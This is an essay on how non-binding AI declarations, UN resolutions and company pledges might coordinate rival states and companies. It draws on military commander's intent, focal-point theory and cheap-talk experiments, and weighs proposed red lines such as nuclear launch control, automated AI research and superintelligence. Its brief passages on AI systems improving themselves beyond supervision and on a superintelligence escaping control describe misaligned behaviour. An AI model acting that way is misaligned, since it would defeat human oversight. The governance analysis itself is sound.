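# Stating a common purpose for AI when no one is in command: declarations, UN resolutions, joint statements and focal points

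## What a commander's intent does, and what is missing when no one commands

A small number of companies and states are building the most capable artificial intelligence systems, and nobody has authority over all of them. The leading companies, usually called frontier AI companies, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. States regulate these companies, buy from them, and compete with one another over what the companies produce. A government can pass laws for the companies on its own territory, but it has little control over a rival state's companies, and no one can give orders to the states. Proposals for a common purpose therefore take the form of summit declarations, United Nations resolutions, statements by scientists and pledges by companies, most of which are not binding.

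Military commanders cannot direct every unit minute by minute, so they briefly state what an operation is for and what should be true when it ends, and leave subordinates to decide how to achieve it. Soldiers call this statement the commander's intent. In a broader sense, intent is any stated common purpose that several actors use to choose their own actions, whether or not a commander issued it. A declaration or pledge on AI would work as intent in this sense if somebody acted differently because of it. The military case helps in judging whether one does, because an army has all the parts that support intent, and it is fairly easy to see which are missing when nobody commands.

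### Commander's intent in Army doctrine

The idea developed in the Prussian army. After Napoleon defeated that army at Jena, reformers concluded that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of that staff in 1857, held that no plan is certain beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force, and that commanders should issue only the most essential orders. The U.S. Army calls leaving decisions to subordinates within a stated purpose "mission command", and sets out its doctrine in *Mission Command* (2019). *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* (Matei and Reed, 2025) still treats the 2019 manual as current.

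The Army defines commander's intent as a short, clear statement of an operation's purpose and of the military situation that should exist at its end. Subordinates should be able to act on it without new orders when the plan breaks down. Commanders choose the format, which may have three parts: purpose, key tasks and end state. The purpose explains how the unit's operation serves the larger one. Key tasks are things the force as a whole must do, such as holding a piece of ground or having a particular effect on the enemy. They belong to no single unit, so any unit that can help with one may do so. The end state describes the conditions the commander wants for the friendly force, the enemy, the terrain and the civilians when the operation is over.

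All this should fit in a brief paragraph that soldiers two levels of command down can remember. During planning, officers use it to choose among courses of action. Once the operation has begun, it limits how far subordinates may depart from the original orders.

The Army's example of a plan that failed is the airborne assault on Sicily. On the night of 9–10 July 1943, 3,400 American paratroopers set out to form a buffer ahead of the 7th Army's landing from the sea. Winds of up to 40 knots blew them far from their drop zones, and they took heavy losses before anyone reached the ground. The plan could no longer be carried out as a list of tasks for particular units in particular places. Small parties of survivors attacked whatever German and Italian forces were nearby, tore down communications lines, set up roadblocks and laid ambushes, rather than spending hours trying to regroup. One force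 at a fraction of its planned strength neutralized 16 pillboxes that controlled key roads. The most exaggerated German reports put the number of attackers at ten times the real figure. Some German commanders counterattacked where there was nobody to fight, and others stayed in their defensive positions, which is roughly what the buffer was supposed to achieve.

The U.S. Army tells this story to teach initiative, and credits much of the success to the scattered groups. The story is weaker evidence that stating an intent changes what people do, because the account does not quote the intent the paratroopers had received, and men with their training might have attacked the nearest enemy anyway. Similarly, an AI company that signs a pledge and then behaves well might have behaved well without it.

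### What the commander adds to the words

An exchange of letters from the American Civil War, which the Army also uses for teaching, shows how a commander's words can guide a subordinate's conduct. On 4 April 1864 Ulysses Grant wrote to William Sherman that he meant all parts of the army to work together towards a common centre. Sherman was to break up Joseph Johnston's Confederate army and do as much damage as he could to the enemy's war resources. Grant left the method to him but asked to see a plan as early as possible. Sherman sent the plan on 10 April and added that he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or against Nathaniel Banks, another Union general. His reply shows that he understood both his own part and how it would help the others.

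Grant's letter worked because Grant was behind it. Doctrine describes several things that a commander supplies besides the words:

- Authorship. Commanders prepare their intent personally and deliver it face to face when they can. William Slim, the British field marshal, recalled that he never wrote a whole operation order during the war, but that he always drafted the paragraph on intention himself. Everyone knows whose purpose it is.
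- Authority. A commander has a lawful right to direct subordinates, by rank or assignment, and the law backs the orders. The Army regards this as a mark that separates commanders from other leaders and managers, though it adds that official authority is rarely enough without the personal kind that comes from experience, reputation and example.
- A ruling on what the words mean. Delivery in person lets a subordinate ask at once about an unclear point. Later, a subordinate who has time reports the new situation and recommends a course of action, and the commander can answer.
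- Revision. Reports come in from the field, and the commander changes the plan and issues fresh guidance. Matei and Reed describe the flow as deliberately uneven, with abundant detail going up and short directives coming down.
- Consequences. Subordinates answer to the commander for how they use the authority they have received. Initiative is a duty under this doctrine, and Army regulations of 1941 threatened more severe censure for inaction than for an error of judgment.

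Commanders also support their subordinates by providing troops, supplies and time, accepting risk on their behalf, and standing behind them when they make mistakes in good faith. An officer who suffers losses by following the intent therefore does not bear them alone. An AI company that holds back a profitable model to comply with a declaration has no superior to make up the loss.

A commander also relies on a common background that no individual could supply. Jensen and Kwon (2025), in *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, trace mission command to education and shared experience. Officers study the same historical cases, play the same decision games and rehearse missions together, and so acquire reference points that can make a one-paragraph intent enough. Even so, the U.S. Army warns that shared understanding is perishable and that commanders cannot take it for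 granted. Ministries in Washington and Beijing and engineers in rival laboratories have far less of this common schooling, so a paragraph they all accept may convey much less.

### Unity of effort without unity of command

Unity of command means that every force in an operation answers to one commander. Soldiers often have to do without it. The U.S. Army expects most of its operations to be multinational, and its possible partners also include civilian agencies, nongovernmental organizations and parts of the private sector. Allied governments have their own interests and restrict what their troops may do through national caveats. They may also measure progress differently because their goals differ. The Army handles these differences mainly through liaison officers and common operating procedures.

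Unity of effort is the military term for working toward a common objective without sharing a chain of command. In guidance on planning with other government agencies, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the senior officers of the American armed services, describe it as coordination and communication toward the same goals, which each agency's work must fit. They acknowledge in the same guidance that the Defense Department has had only "intermittent success" in planning this way with civilian agencies and foreign partners. Competitors will probably be harder to coordinate, because those agencies serve the same government and the foreign partners have agreed to cooperate.

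The doctrine is a little unclear about how far the methods of mission command reach beyond the military. In a paper on cooperation between organizations, the Joint Chiefs of Staff extend trust and shared understanding to outside partners. In their paper on mission command, they tie the method to military subordinates and discuss the contribution of other partners under a separate concept. The two papers may differ mostly in emphasis. Either way, partners can share an understanding with a commander without having to obey the commander.

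This partly answers the objection that common action needs a single boss. But unity of effort depends on somebody having already settled the goals. American agencies have a president above them, and allied governments negotiate an objective before their troops deploy. It also depends on places to coordinate, such as joint planning staffs. There is usually still a commander, too. The advice on outside partners is to bring their views into "the commander's decision cycle", and nations in a coalition normally give its commander some authority, though seldom absolute authority. Most importantly, the partners have chosen to work together. Frontier AI companies, by contrast, compete for customers, researchers and computing power, and the leading states compete for military and economic advantage, so some of the actors whose restraint matters most are trying to get ahead of one another.

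### The texts that AI actors have instead

Four kinds of text are meant to give these actors a common purpose. A declaration is a non-binding text that governments endorse, sometimes together with companies, usually at a summit. An example is the Bletchley Declaration, from the British AI summit of November 2023. A resolution is a text that a UN body adopts by consensus or by vote, such as the General Assembly's March 2024 resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. A joint statement is a text signed by individuals such as scientists, employees or executives. The best known is a single sentence from May 2023 that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. A company pledge is a voluntary commitment that AI companies make to a government or at a summit, such as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments made in Seoul in May 2024.

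Declarations, UN resolutions, joint statements and company pledges lack different parts of what a commander supplies. Delegations negotiate a declaration line by line, so it has many authors, and a reader unsure of a phrase has no single person to ask. The General Assembly can return to a subject and revise its language year after year, but it cannot make a company comply. People who sign a joint statement speak for themselves, so an executive's signature does not commit the firm. Company pledges come closest to the people who make the decisions, because the company controls the conduct it makes promises about. But it may also be the only judge of whether it has kept its word, and it can rewrite its own policy.

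### Five conditions for a text to work as intent

To serve some of a commander's functions, a text must achieve by other means what an army gets from its structure. The conditions below, which no Army manual lists, are inferred from the doctrine and adapted to actors who need not obey.

- Direction: the text rules out some act that someone would otherwise take. The Army wants orders that are neither so detailed that they stifle initiative nor so general that they give too little guidance, and it treats intent as the limit of a subordinate's freedom. A call for AI that benefits humanity excludes nothing that any company admits to planning. A commitment not to release a model that has failed a named test does exclude something.
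- Common knowledge: everyone knows the text, knows that the others know it, and so on. An officer who hears the commander brief the staff also sees who else is in the room. Publishing a long communiqué on a website achieves less, because each reader may doubt that the others have read it or taken it seriously.
- Confidence: each actor expects enough of the others to act on the text. Army doctrine asks commanders to trust the officers leading neighbouring units as well as their own superiors and subordinates, because trust lets them fit their moves to a neighbour's without detailed instructions. Sherman's promise to keep Johnston busy was useful to Banks only if Banks could count on it. In the same way, a company that delays a release while its rivals go ahead may lose business and make nobody safer.
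- Uptake: an actor changes its plans because of the text, and not merely in line with it. A company that had already decided to test its models and then pledges to test them has kept its pledge without any uptake. Better evidence would be a schedule or a budget that moved after the text appeared, together with some sign that the text was the reason.
- Interpretation: the actors accept some way of settling what the words mean as events change. A subordinate can ask the commander. Signatories who have promised "adequate safeguards" will need an answer too when a model does something the drafters never imagined, and it might come from a later summit, a technical standard or an independent body, provided that the signatories accept it.

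The conditions can conflict. Negotiators can most easily collect signatures for a text that rules out little. A precise text with three signatories may give clear direction but leave everyone unsure about the actors who did not sign. People can also achieve some of this coordination without a document, by converging on a focal point, an option that each expects the others to find obvious. Actors who accept the same sentence may still want different things from it, so a long list of signatures is weak evidence of a shared intention.

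Uptake bears most directly on whether a text made a difference. Direction, common knowledge and confidence give an actor reasons to change its plans. Interpretation matters more afterwards, when a company with a new model to sell could otherwise read the text as allowing the release it had already planned.

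## How a public text can coordinate actors who need not obey it

A text that nobody has to obey can still affect what people do if it changes what they expect others to do. Two of the five conditions, common knowledge and confidence, concern these expectations. The theory behind them grew out of simple puzzles about people who want to do the same thing but cannot talk to one another.

### Focal points

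Thomas Schelling, an American economist, set out the idea in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In his best-known puzzle, two people must meet in New York City but have not agreed on a place or time. More than half of the people he asked chose Grand Central Station and almost all chose noon, whereas two people choosing at random would hardly ever meet.

Schelling's respondents lived in New Haven, Connecticut, and Grand Central was probably the New York landmark they most obviously had in common, though it has no special merit as a meeting place. Schelling called such an option a focal point. The legal scholar McAdams (2000) collects more of Schelling's results in *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law*. When people had to match a partner's call of heads or tails, 86 percent said heads. When they had to name the same positive number as their partner, 40 percent said 1. In another puzzle,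 paratroopers had to find each other using only a map, and people generally sent them to the one bridge or the one house on it.

These were informal exercises, but later experiments support them. Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden (1994) asked 88 people to name any flower they liked, and 35.2 percent said "rose". When they offered another 90 people a higher payment for naming the same flower as an anonymous partner, 66.7 percent said "rose". Many in the second group had presumably thought of another flower first, then worked out what a stranger would be likely to say. The second group did significantly better at matching on 19 of the 20 questions. So people reason about what is obvious to others, and a well-known public text could give them something to reason from.

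Schelling was especially interested in how enemies coordinate. Two states fighting a limited war both want to keep it limited, but they may be unable to negotiate the limits, so each has to judge from the other's conduct where it will stop. He argued that they tend to settle on limits that differ in kind from the alternatives, such as a river, a border or a class of weapon. For example, neither side used poison gas on the battlefields of Europe in the Second World War. A rule permitting some gas would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom, whereas "no gas" was, in Schelling's words, "simple and unambiguous".

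He made the same argument about nuclear weapons. Governments treat a small nuclear bomb differently from a large load of ordinary explosive that might do as much damage, because everyone recognizes the distinction and expects everyone else to recognize it. If one side used a single small nuclear bomb against a military target, the other would have no equally obvious place to expect it to stop.

Lines like these are qualitative, because they depend on whether something happens rather than how much of it, and both sides can easily see them. The victim of a gas or nuclear attack also knows at once that the enemy has used the weapon. A focal point explains why a limit settles in one place rather than another, but fear of reprisal may explain much of why both sides in Europe respected the limit on gas, since each held stocks and could have retaliated.

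### Common knowledge

I will go to Grand Central to meet you only if I expect you to go there. You will go only if you expect me to, so I must also expect you to expect me, and so on without end. The philosopher David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), called this full series of beliefs common knowledge. Nobody can think through an infinite series, but McAdams argues that it should be enough for people to hold the first belief or two and have good reason for the rest. In the same way, someone who knows how to multiply has reason to believe that 48 times 24 is 1,152 before working it out.

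Michael Chwe, a political scientist, uses this idea in *Rational Ritual* (2001) to explain public ceremonies. In one of his examples, two colleagues are on a crowded bus, one near the front door and the other near the back. A friend on the pavement shouts to them to get off and join him for a drink. Each wants to go, but only if the other does. Both may hear the shout and still stay on the bus, because neither can be sure that the other heard it. If they catch each other's eye as he shouts, they can be sure, and both can get off.

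Chwe explains some advertising in the same way. Apple introduced the Macintosh in a television commercial during the 1984 Super Bowl, the final of the American football season. The machine was incompatible with other personal computers, so it would be worth more to each buyer if many others bought one too. Anyone watching the game knew that millions of others were watching, and that those others knew it too. If the same number of people had seen the commercial on different nights, they would have learned as much about the computer but less about who else had seen it.

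Suppose five AI companies each assure the British government, privately and truthfully, that they would delay a dangerous model if the other four did. Each company knows only its own promise. The government could pass the promises on, but each company would then have to trust the government's account, and still wouldn't know what the others had heard about its own. If all five announced the promise together on one stage, they would settle these doubts at once. This is a reason to hold a summit even when officials have already agreed every word of the declaration.

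A public signing ceremony makes the words of a statement common knowledge, but it does less to show that the signers mean them. Their promise may be cheap talk, meaning that they give up nothing by making it and are not bound by it. People who watch five executives sign a statement can leave with a shared belief that none of the five will act on it.

### Law without the threat of punishment

Economists usually explain obedience to law by the penalties for breaking it. McAdams proposed that law also works by giving people a focal point. His simplest case is a country with no custom about which side of the road to drive on. Two approaching drivers lose nothing if they follow the same rule and 20 each if they follow different ones. The government announces that drivers should keep left, and everyone knows it never enforces its announcements. Drivers keep left anyway, because each now expects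 the others to and wants to avoid a crash. They need not respect the government or think left is better.

This works because the drivers want the same thing. McAdams contrasts their situation with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by letting the other down, whatever the other does. Knowing more about the other player's plans cannot help there, and somebody has to change the rewards or penalties. If AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, so that each gains by racing ahead even when all the others have stopped, a declaration will not slow them. It might if they are in an assurance game, where each would rather hold back as long as the others do.

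Most real situations involve some shared interest and some conflict. McAdams borrows an example from Schelling, in which a bystander steps into a jammed crossroads and starts directing traffic. The driver he holds back would rather go first, but she can see that the other driver is about to move, and waiting is better than a collision. The white line down the middle of a road works in a similar way. Each driver might like more than half of the road, but the line fixes how much of it each expects the other to use. The line can be somewhat off-centre and still work, but drivers would ignore it if the government painted it so far to one side that a car no longer fitted in the narrow lane.

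For several hundred years, courts in medieval Iceland gave judgments and set penalties, but there were no police or sheriffs to carry them out. The winner had to gather his relatives and enforce the ruling himself. A judgment made this easier, and it gave the loser's allies an excuse to stay out of the fight. McAdams attributes part of the effect to expectations, since both families now assumed that the winner would press his claim and the loser would back down. The courts still depended on private force, however. The closest equivalent for an AI pledge would be customers, employees or governments who act against a company once a public text has made the company's breach plain.

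McAdams gives several reasons why a law may coordinate people better than other messages. More people hear about it, and officials whose past announcements were followed gain a reputation that makes their next one more effective. A law also stands out from other messages. He imagines a country choosing among three systems of measurement, each of which already has many endorsements. One more ordinary endorsement would change nothing, because nobody could tell which system was ahead, but a single statement from the state might settle the matter because it is the only one of its kind.

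AI governance has accumulated several summit declarations, UN resolutions, sets of company pledges and open letters since 2023. Another text of the same sort may not stand out, even if it is better written. To coordinate actors, a new text would have to differ visibly from the rest, perhaps because of who signed it together. The leaders of the United States and China rarely endorse the same statement about weapons, so people notice when they do.

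Other legal scholars doubt that expectations matter so much. Nadler (2017), reviewing McAdams's later book alongside one by Frederick Schauer, describes Schauer's view that law almost always changes behaviour through coercion. Gulati, another reviewer, wrote from his home town in India, where most drivers treated a stop sign as a suggestion, and a driver who made a full stop would probably have caused an accident. The sign was as public there as anywhere, but it had not led drivers to expect that others would stop. Posner argues more generally, in *Richard McAdams' The Expressive Powers of Law*, that models of this kind can show that cooperation is consistent with rational behaviour but are less good at showing that it must follow, and so they seem to explain too much. McAdams claims only that scholars should not ignore the effect, and in 2000 he said that it still needed testing.

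### Experiments with messages and unequal payoffs

Messages from outside work very well when the players do not care which option they settle on. McAdams describes a two-person game with three equally good ways to match, in which a suggestion from the experimenters raised successful coordination from 40 to 98 percent. In a four-person game, the experimenters let one randomly chosen player announce a likely choice. Coordination rose from 17.8 to 78.9 percent, although that player had no authority and the announcement was not binding.

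Players who prefer different options are harder to coordinate. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) asked people to imagine playing with a University of Chicago student and to choose between two Chicago skyscrapers, one of them the famous Sears Tower. When meeting at either building paid both players the same, 90 percent of 60 people chose the Sears Tower. In another version, one player would get $101 and the other $100, and the building determined who got the extra dollar. Only 60 percent of 99 people then chose the Sears Tower. Two people drawn from the first group would have met about 82 percent of the time, compared with about half the time at best in the second version, which is no better than chance.

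A one-dollar difference had undone most of the advantage of a famous landmark. People might overlook such a small difference if they had more to lose by failing to meet. Parravano and Poulsen (2015), in *Stake Size and the Power of Focal Points in Coordination Games*, tested this with 288 students at the University of East Anglia, who had to choose the same letter, A or B, as a partner. They varied the size of the prize and whether the two players preferred different letters.

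| Prize for matching | Chance that two players match | Prize when each prefers a different letter | Chance that two players match |
|---|---|---|---|
| £0.50 each | 74.6% | £0.50 and £0.60 | 49.7% |
| £5 each | 71.6% | £5 and £6 | 50.0% |
| £15 each | 95.8% | £15 and £18 | 49.7% |

The highest stakes made people converge on A almost every time when the prizes were equal, but raising the stakes had no effect when the prizes were unequal. Similarly, states and companies may all fear the same AI catastrophe and still fail to agree on a limit, because one limit favours the leading company and another favours its pursuers. This counts against the common hope in AI governance that they will agree once they appreciate how much is at risk.

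Vagueness about who gains does not seem to solve the problem either. In *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining*, Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) had pairs of players claim discs on a table, where they could coordinate by each taking the nearer disc. In some games, each player knew only what the discs were worth to them. This information could not help them coordinate, but they acted on it anyway and did no better than players who knew their interests conflicted. When neither player knew the exact values, the positions of the discs helped more, though still less than when there was no conflict.

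Players are more likely to choose a compromise when it is fair. Isoni and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which two options paid one player 10 and the other 9, each favoring a different player, and a third paid both players 9. The third option gave nobody the top prize, yet 69 percent of players chose it. When it paid 9 and 8 instead, only 5.6 percent did. An outsider's recommendation also works better when it is even-handed. McAdams describes an experiment in which players could divide ten units as 7 and 3, 5 and 5, or 3 and 7. When the experimenters kept recommending the same unequal split, more than half of the players ignored them and stayed with the equal one. When the experimenters alternated which side got more, everyone eventually followed the recommendation.

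The experiment closest to McAdams's theory used a hawk/dove game, also known as chicken. In his version, a hawk facing a dove gets 2 and the dove gets nothing. Two doves get 1 each, and two hawks lose 2 each. So each player wants to be the hawk but would rather give way than fight. In *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance* (2005), McAdams and Nadler gave players of such a game messages that highlighted one of the outcomes in which one side gives way. Players tended towards the highlighted outcome, even when an openly random mechanical process had picked it. According to a draft of the paper, a message from another participant had a significantly stronger effect than a random one only when the experimenters had chosen that participant on merit.

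This is good evidence that an unenforced message can change the behavior of people whose interests conflict, and it suggests that a public text has more influence than a label such as the letter A. But the players learned which of them should yield, not how to sustain mutual restraint. If both play dove, either could do better by switching to hawk, so no message can make that outcome stable by changing expectations alone. A public statement that every AI company should hold back therefore needs more than a change in expectations to work, unless the companies are already in an assurance game.

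The participants in these experiments were also strangers making small decisions. AI companies deal with one another for years, which lets them learn and retaliate but also gives them time to find ways round a rule. What counts as obvious may also differ between countries, so negotiators in Washington and Beijing may not see the same line as the obvious one. Jackson and Xing, in *Culture-dependent strategies in coordination games*, studied more than 1,000 online players, mostly from India and the United States. The Indian players chose the unequal outcomes more often, while the Americans were more willing to accept a slightly smaller total for an equal split. Evidence from outside the laboratory is scarce, and a follow-up study, *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law*, describes the theory as exceedingly difficult to test in the field.

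### Three proposed lines for AI

Like "no gas", a good limit on AI would forbid a kind of act rather than a quantity, be recognizable to rivals without a long explanation, and not plainly favour one of them. It would help a great deal if outsiders could tell when someone had crossed it, since companies will have little confidence in a limit that their rivals can cross in secret.

Human control of nuclear launch is the most conspicuous candidate for a focal point, and the American and Chinese presidents affirmed it in November 2024. The principle fits in one sentence, applies equally to both sides, and rests on a clear difference in kind between a person ordering a launch and a machine doing so. It is also easy to accept, because neither government has said that it wants to hand the decision to software. The principle is therefore easier to keep but gives less direction, since it may rule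 out nothing that either government was planning.

The line becomes less clear inside a command centre. An officer might have four minutes to approve a strike that one AI system has recommended, based on warning data that another has interpreted. A person would still give the order, but might have no practical basis for refusing. Outsiders could not see this happening, because states hide their nuclear command systems and a government could change who or what makes the decision by altering software, which satellites cannot photograph. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter in the 1980s to make retaliation possible if its leaders were dead. Accounts differ on how automatic it was, and the Western public heard about it only in the early 1990s. A nuclear explosion is impossible to miss, but the line would already have failed by the time the explosion revealed that a machine had made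 the decision.

Many researchers regard AI that automates AI research as the most important threshold, because AI systems that build better AI systems could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to supervise it. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. The statement is a good argument for drawing a line here, and human approval at least sounds like a yes-or-no test.

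In practice, AI research is automated by degrees. AI systems already write code for their developers and help to run experiments. A company can hand over a little more of the work each month without any one month clearly crossing a line. "No AI in AI research" would have been as simple a rule as "no gas", but companies passed that point long ago, so any later limit has to specify how much automation is too much. Requiring human approval does not solve this problem, because one manager could approve a thousand experiments with a single click. The work also takes place on a company's own computers, so rivals would see only that its models were improving quickly, which might have other causes. Inspectors with access to computing records and staff could find out more, but the limit would then depend on inspection rather than on being easy for everyone to see.

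**Superintelligence** was defined by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2014 as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain of interest. A public statement in October 2025 called for a prohibition on developing it until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely, and strong public support. The word is memorable, and a ban would apply to every developer and be easier to explain than a permitted amount. Superintelligence may be the strongest of the three as a rallying point for public opinion.

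Superintelligence works much less well as a test of conduct. In *AGI Is Not a Milestone* (2025), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue against treating artificial general intelligence, which usually means roughly human-level ability across many tasks, as a threshold like the first atomic bomb. Nobody could doubt that the bomb had gone off, but an AI system can be far better than people at some tasks and unreliable at others, and experts looking at the same results may disagree about what to call it. Superintelligence sets a higher bar but has the same problem. A developer might also exaggerate its system's abilities to impress investors or understate them to avoid a ban. Those who fear superintelligence most also think the first one could be beyond anyone's control, in which case recognizing it after it was built would be too late to help.

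Some advocates therefore want a limit on something easier to measure, set well short of the danger. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares admit that nobody knows how much computing power would be too much, and suggest starting with a limit as low as eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 for anyone without outside monitoring. The European Union's AI Act uses a much higher threshold, and only to impose extra duties on developers of general-purpose models. It presumes that such a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Round numbers are focal for much the same reason that 1 was in Schelling's exercise, and large data centres are hard to hide. But as developers learn to build the same capability with less computing, a fixed number gradually stops marking the intended danger. Somebody then has to revise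 it, and it is harder for everyone to expect others to respect a number that keeps changing.

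## When a pledge without enforcement gives others reason to act

A declaration can slow AI companies down if they are in an assurance game, but not if they are in a prisoner's dilemma. A small game with invented payoffs shows how confident a company in an assurance game must be that the others will slow down for it to do the same, and how small a change in the payoffs turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma.

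### A game with two companies

Two companies each choose whether to hold back a dangerous kind of AI development or race ahead. Neither learns of the other's choice in time to react. Each number is the value of an outcome to the company choosing, counting everything it cares about, including profit and the risk of catastrophe.

| | The other company holds back | The other company races |
|---|---|---|
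| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the chance that the other company holds back. A company that holds back can expect 4p, because it gets 4 if the other does the same and nothing if not. A company that races can expect 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. Holding back is at least as good as racing when 4p ≥ 2 + p, which means p ≥ 2/3.

If each company puts the chance that the other will hold back at one half, both race and get 2, although both would have preferred the outcome worth 4. If they then sign a declaration and each raises its estimate to 70 percent, holding back becomes the better choice for both, even though the declaration carries no penalty. A declaration that raised the estimate from 10 to 60 percent would have changed their beliefs much more, but both would still race.

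This is an assurance game, in which a pledge can matter by raising a company's confidence in its rival's restraint above a threshold. Suppose instead that a company racing alone gets 5 rather than 3, perhaps because whoever finishes first can dominate the market. Racing is then worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, and holding back matches it only if p is at least 2, which is impossible for a probability. The game is now a prisoner's dilemma, and a company would race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back, since 5 is more than 4.

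The more a company gains by racing alone, the more confident it must be in the others before it holds back. When racing alone is worth 3.5, it needs to be 80 percent confident, and at 4 it needs to be certain. The number of companies also matters. Suppose there are five, and a single racer leaves the others with nothing. If each company is 90 percent likely to hold back and they decide independently, the chance that a given company's four rivals all hold back is about 66 percent, just short of the two-thirds it needs. *The Stag Hunt*, a study of this type of game, similarly describes cooperation as harder to achieve among many players than between two.

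### Whether to believe the promise

It isn't obvious why the declaration in this example raised each company's estimate to 70 percent, since the companies gave up nothing by signing. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives two tests for whether to believe such a message. A message is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. It is self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. If someone wants to have dinner with a colleague and says "I'm off to Eatery 2," the message passes both tests. A promise to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma fails both.

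In the assurance game, a promise to hold back passes only one of these tests. It is self-committing, because a company that expects its rival to believe the promise and hold back does better by holding back too. But a company that intends to race also wants its rival to hold back, since its payoff is then 3 instead of 2. A company would therefore make the same promise whether or not it meant to keep it. From this, the game theorist Robert Aumann drew the strong conclusion, in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), that such an agreement gives the players no information about what either will do.

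Farrell and Rabin took the argument seriously but suspected that talk would help anyway. They gave the example of two firms that dominate a market. One proposes that both cut output to raise the price, but it would want its rival to cut output even if it planned to cheat. Competition law still discourages such conversations on the assumption that they can work, and experiments generally support that assumption. AI companies that discuss slowing down together may face the same legal suspicion.

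Economists have since tested Aumann's claim. *Communication in Coordination Games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment in which a player who chose the safe option got 800 whatever the partner did. If both players took a risk, they got 1,000 each, but a player who took it alone got nothing. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) reports that in the later rounds, pairs reached the better outcome 0 percent of the time without messages, 53 percent when one player announced an intention, and 90 percent when both did. But a player who meant to play safe in this game had no reason to mislead the other, so Aumann's objection did not apply.

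Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, changed the payoffs so that a player who chose the safe option got 900 if the partner took the risk and 700 if not. Two-way messages had raised the frequency of the better outcome from 2 to 70 percent in a repeat of the original game, but in this one they raised it only from 5.5 to 18.5 percent. When both players announced that they would take the risk, fewer than half of their choices matched the announcement. Messages also raised the share of pairs whose players chose differently from each other from 27 to 47 percent, and in those pairs the player who took the risk got nothing. A pledge can therefore leave an honest signatory worse off than if nobody had spoken.

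Charness got much more encouraging results in Barcelona. One of his games is the worked game above with each payoff multiplied by ten and 50 added. One player in each pair marked a slip of paper to show an intended choice, and then both chose. Pairs reached the better outcome 84 percent of the time with the message and 21 percent without it. Two riskier versions gave similar results. Most players believed the message and did better as a result, though Aumann's logic may be sound.

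Charness also ran a prisoner's dilemma as a check. Players promised to cooperate 79 percent of the time and kept the promise about 10 percent of the time. Players in the other games therefore had some reason to keep their word beyond having put it in writing.

In another variation, the sender had to choose an action before sending the message, and the receiver knew this. The better outcome became less common, occurring 38 percent of the time. Two of the six groups cooperated almost throughout, two almost stopped cooperating, and two stayed mixed. Farrell had predicted that the order would matter. AI companies often sign pledges after they have fixed their research plans and ordered their chips, and rivals may reasonably give less weight to a promise made at that point.

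The number of people who send messages also seems to matter. When Charness used the payoffs from Clark and colleagues but let only one player send a message, pairs reached the better outcome 84 percent of the time, so the payoffs alone cannot explain the poor results in Manchester. Agranov (2024), in *Communication in stag hunt games*, compared one-way and two-way messages in a single online experiment with 136 people, and one-way messages again did better. She also tested a game in which only one player gained from moving to the better joint outcome.

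| Experiment | No messages | One player announces | Both announce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues: safe player has no reason to mislead | 0% | 53% | 90% |
| Clark and colleagues: same game | 2% | not tested | 70% |
| Clark and colleagues: safe player has a reason to mislead | 5.5% | not tested | 18.5% |
| Charness: safe player has a reason to mislead, three versions combined | 16% | 86% | not tested |
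| Agranov: both players gain | 20% | 90% | 51% |
| Agranov: only one player gains | 2% | 27% | 28% |

The figures show how often pairs reached the outcome with the higher total payoff. The last row is the most worrying for AI because fewer than half of the one-way messages in that game proposed the better outcome, although players usually acted on the messages they received. A company with a comfortable lead may likewise see little benefit to itself in an agreement that would help its competitors and the public.

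As in the focal-point experiments, the players were strangers with little at stake. AI companies have reputations to protect, which should make their promises more believable, but they also have far more to gain by breaking them. The experiments still show that a promise can help without a penalty for breaking it, provided both sides gain from keeping it.

### What good compliance can hide

States keep most of their agreements, usually for reasons that have little to do with enforcement. Some scholars of international law, including Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, concluded that states break agreements mainly because the wording is ambiguous or they lack the capacity to comply. On this view, help and discussion do more good than punishment. If they are right, the lack of penalties in AI declarations may not matter much.

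Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, replied with a story about a school orchestra. A school board member cuts rehearsals by 75 percent, attends the concerts and hears no more mistakes than at concerts in a district that made no cuts. She decides rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestra may have switched to easier pieces. Similarly, states choose what to sign and tend to avoid agreements they expect to break.

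Downs and colleagues therefore look at an agreement's depth, meaning how much it requires states to change what they would otherwise have done. They find that many well-kept agreements were shallow. The second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. The Montreal Protocol limited the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but most of the emissions cuts came before states ratified it.

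A state can gain more by breaking a deeper agreement. One study models two states that agree to lower their tariffs. In the model, a 5 percent cut holds if each state expects two periods of retaliation for breaking it. The deepest cut that can hold is about 37 percent, and it requires the threat of permanent retaliation. The study also finds a similar pattern in trade and in European integration, where states strengthened enforcement as their commitments grew more demanding.

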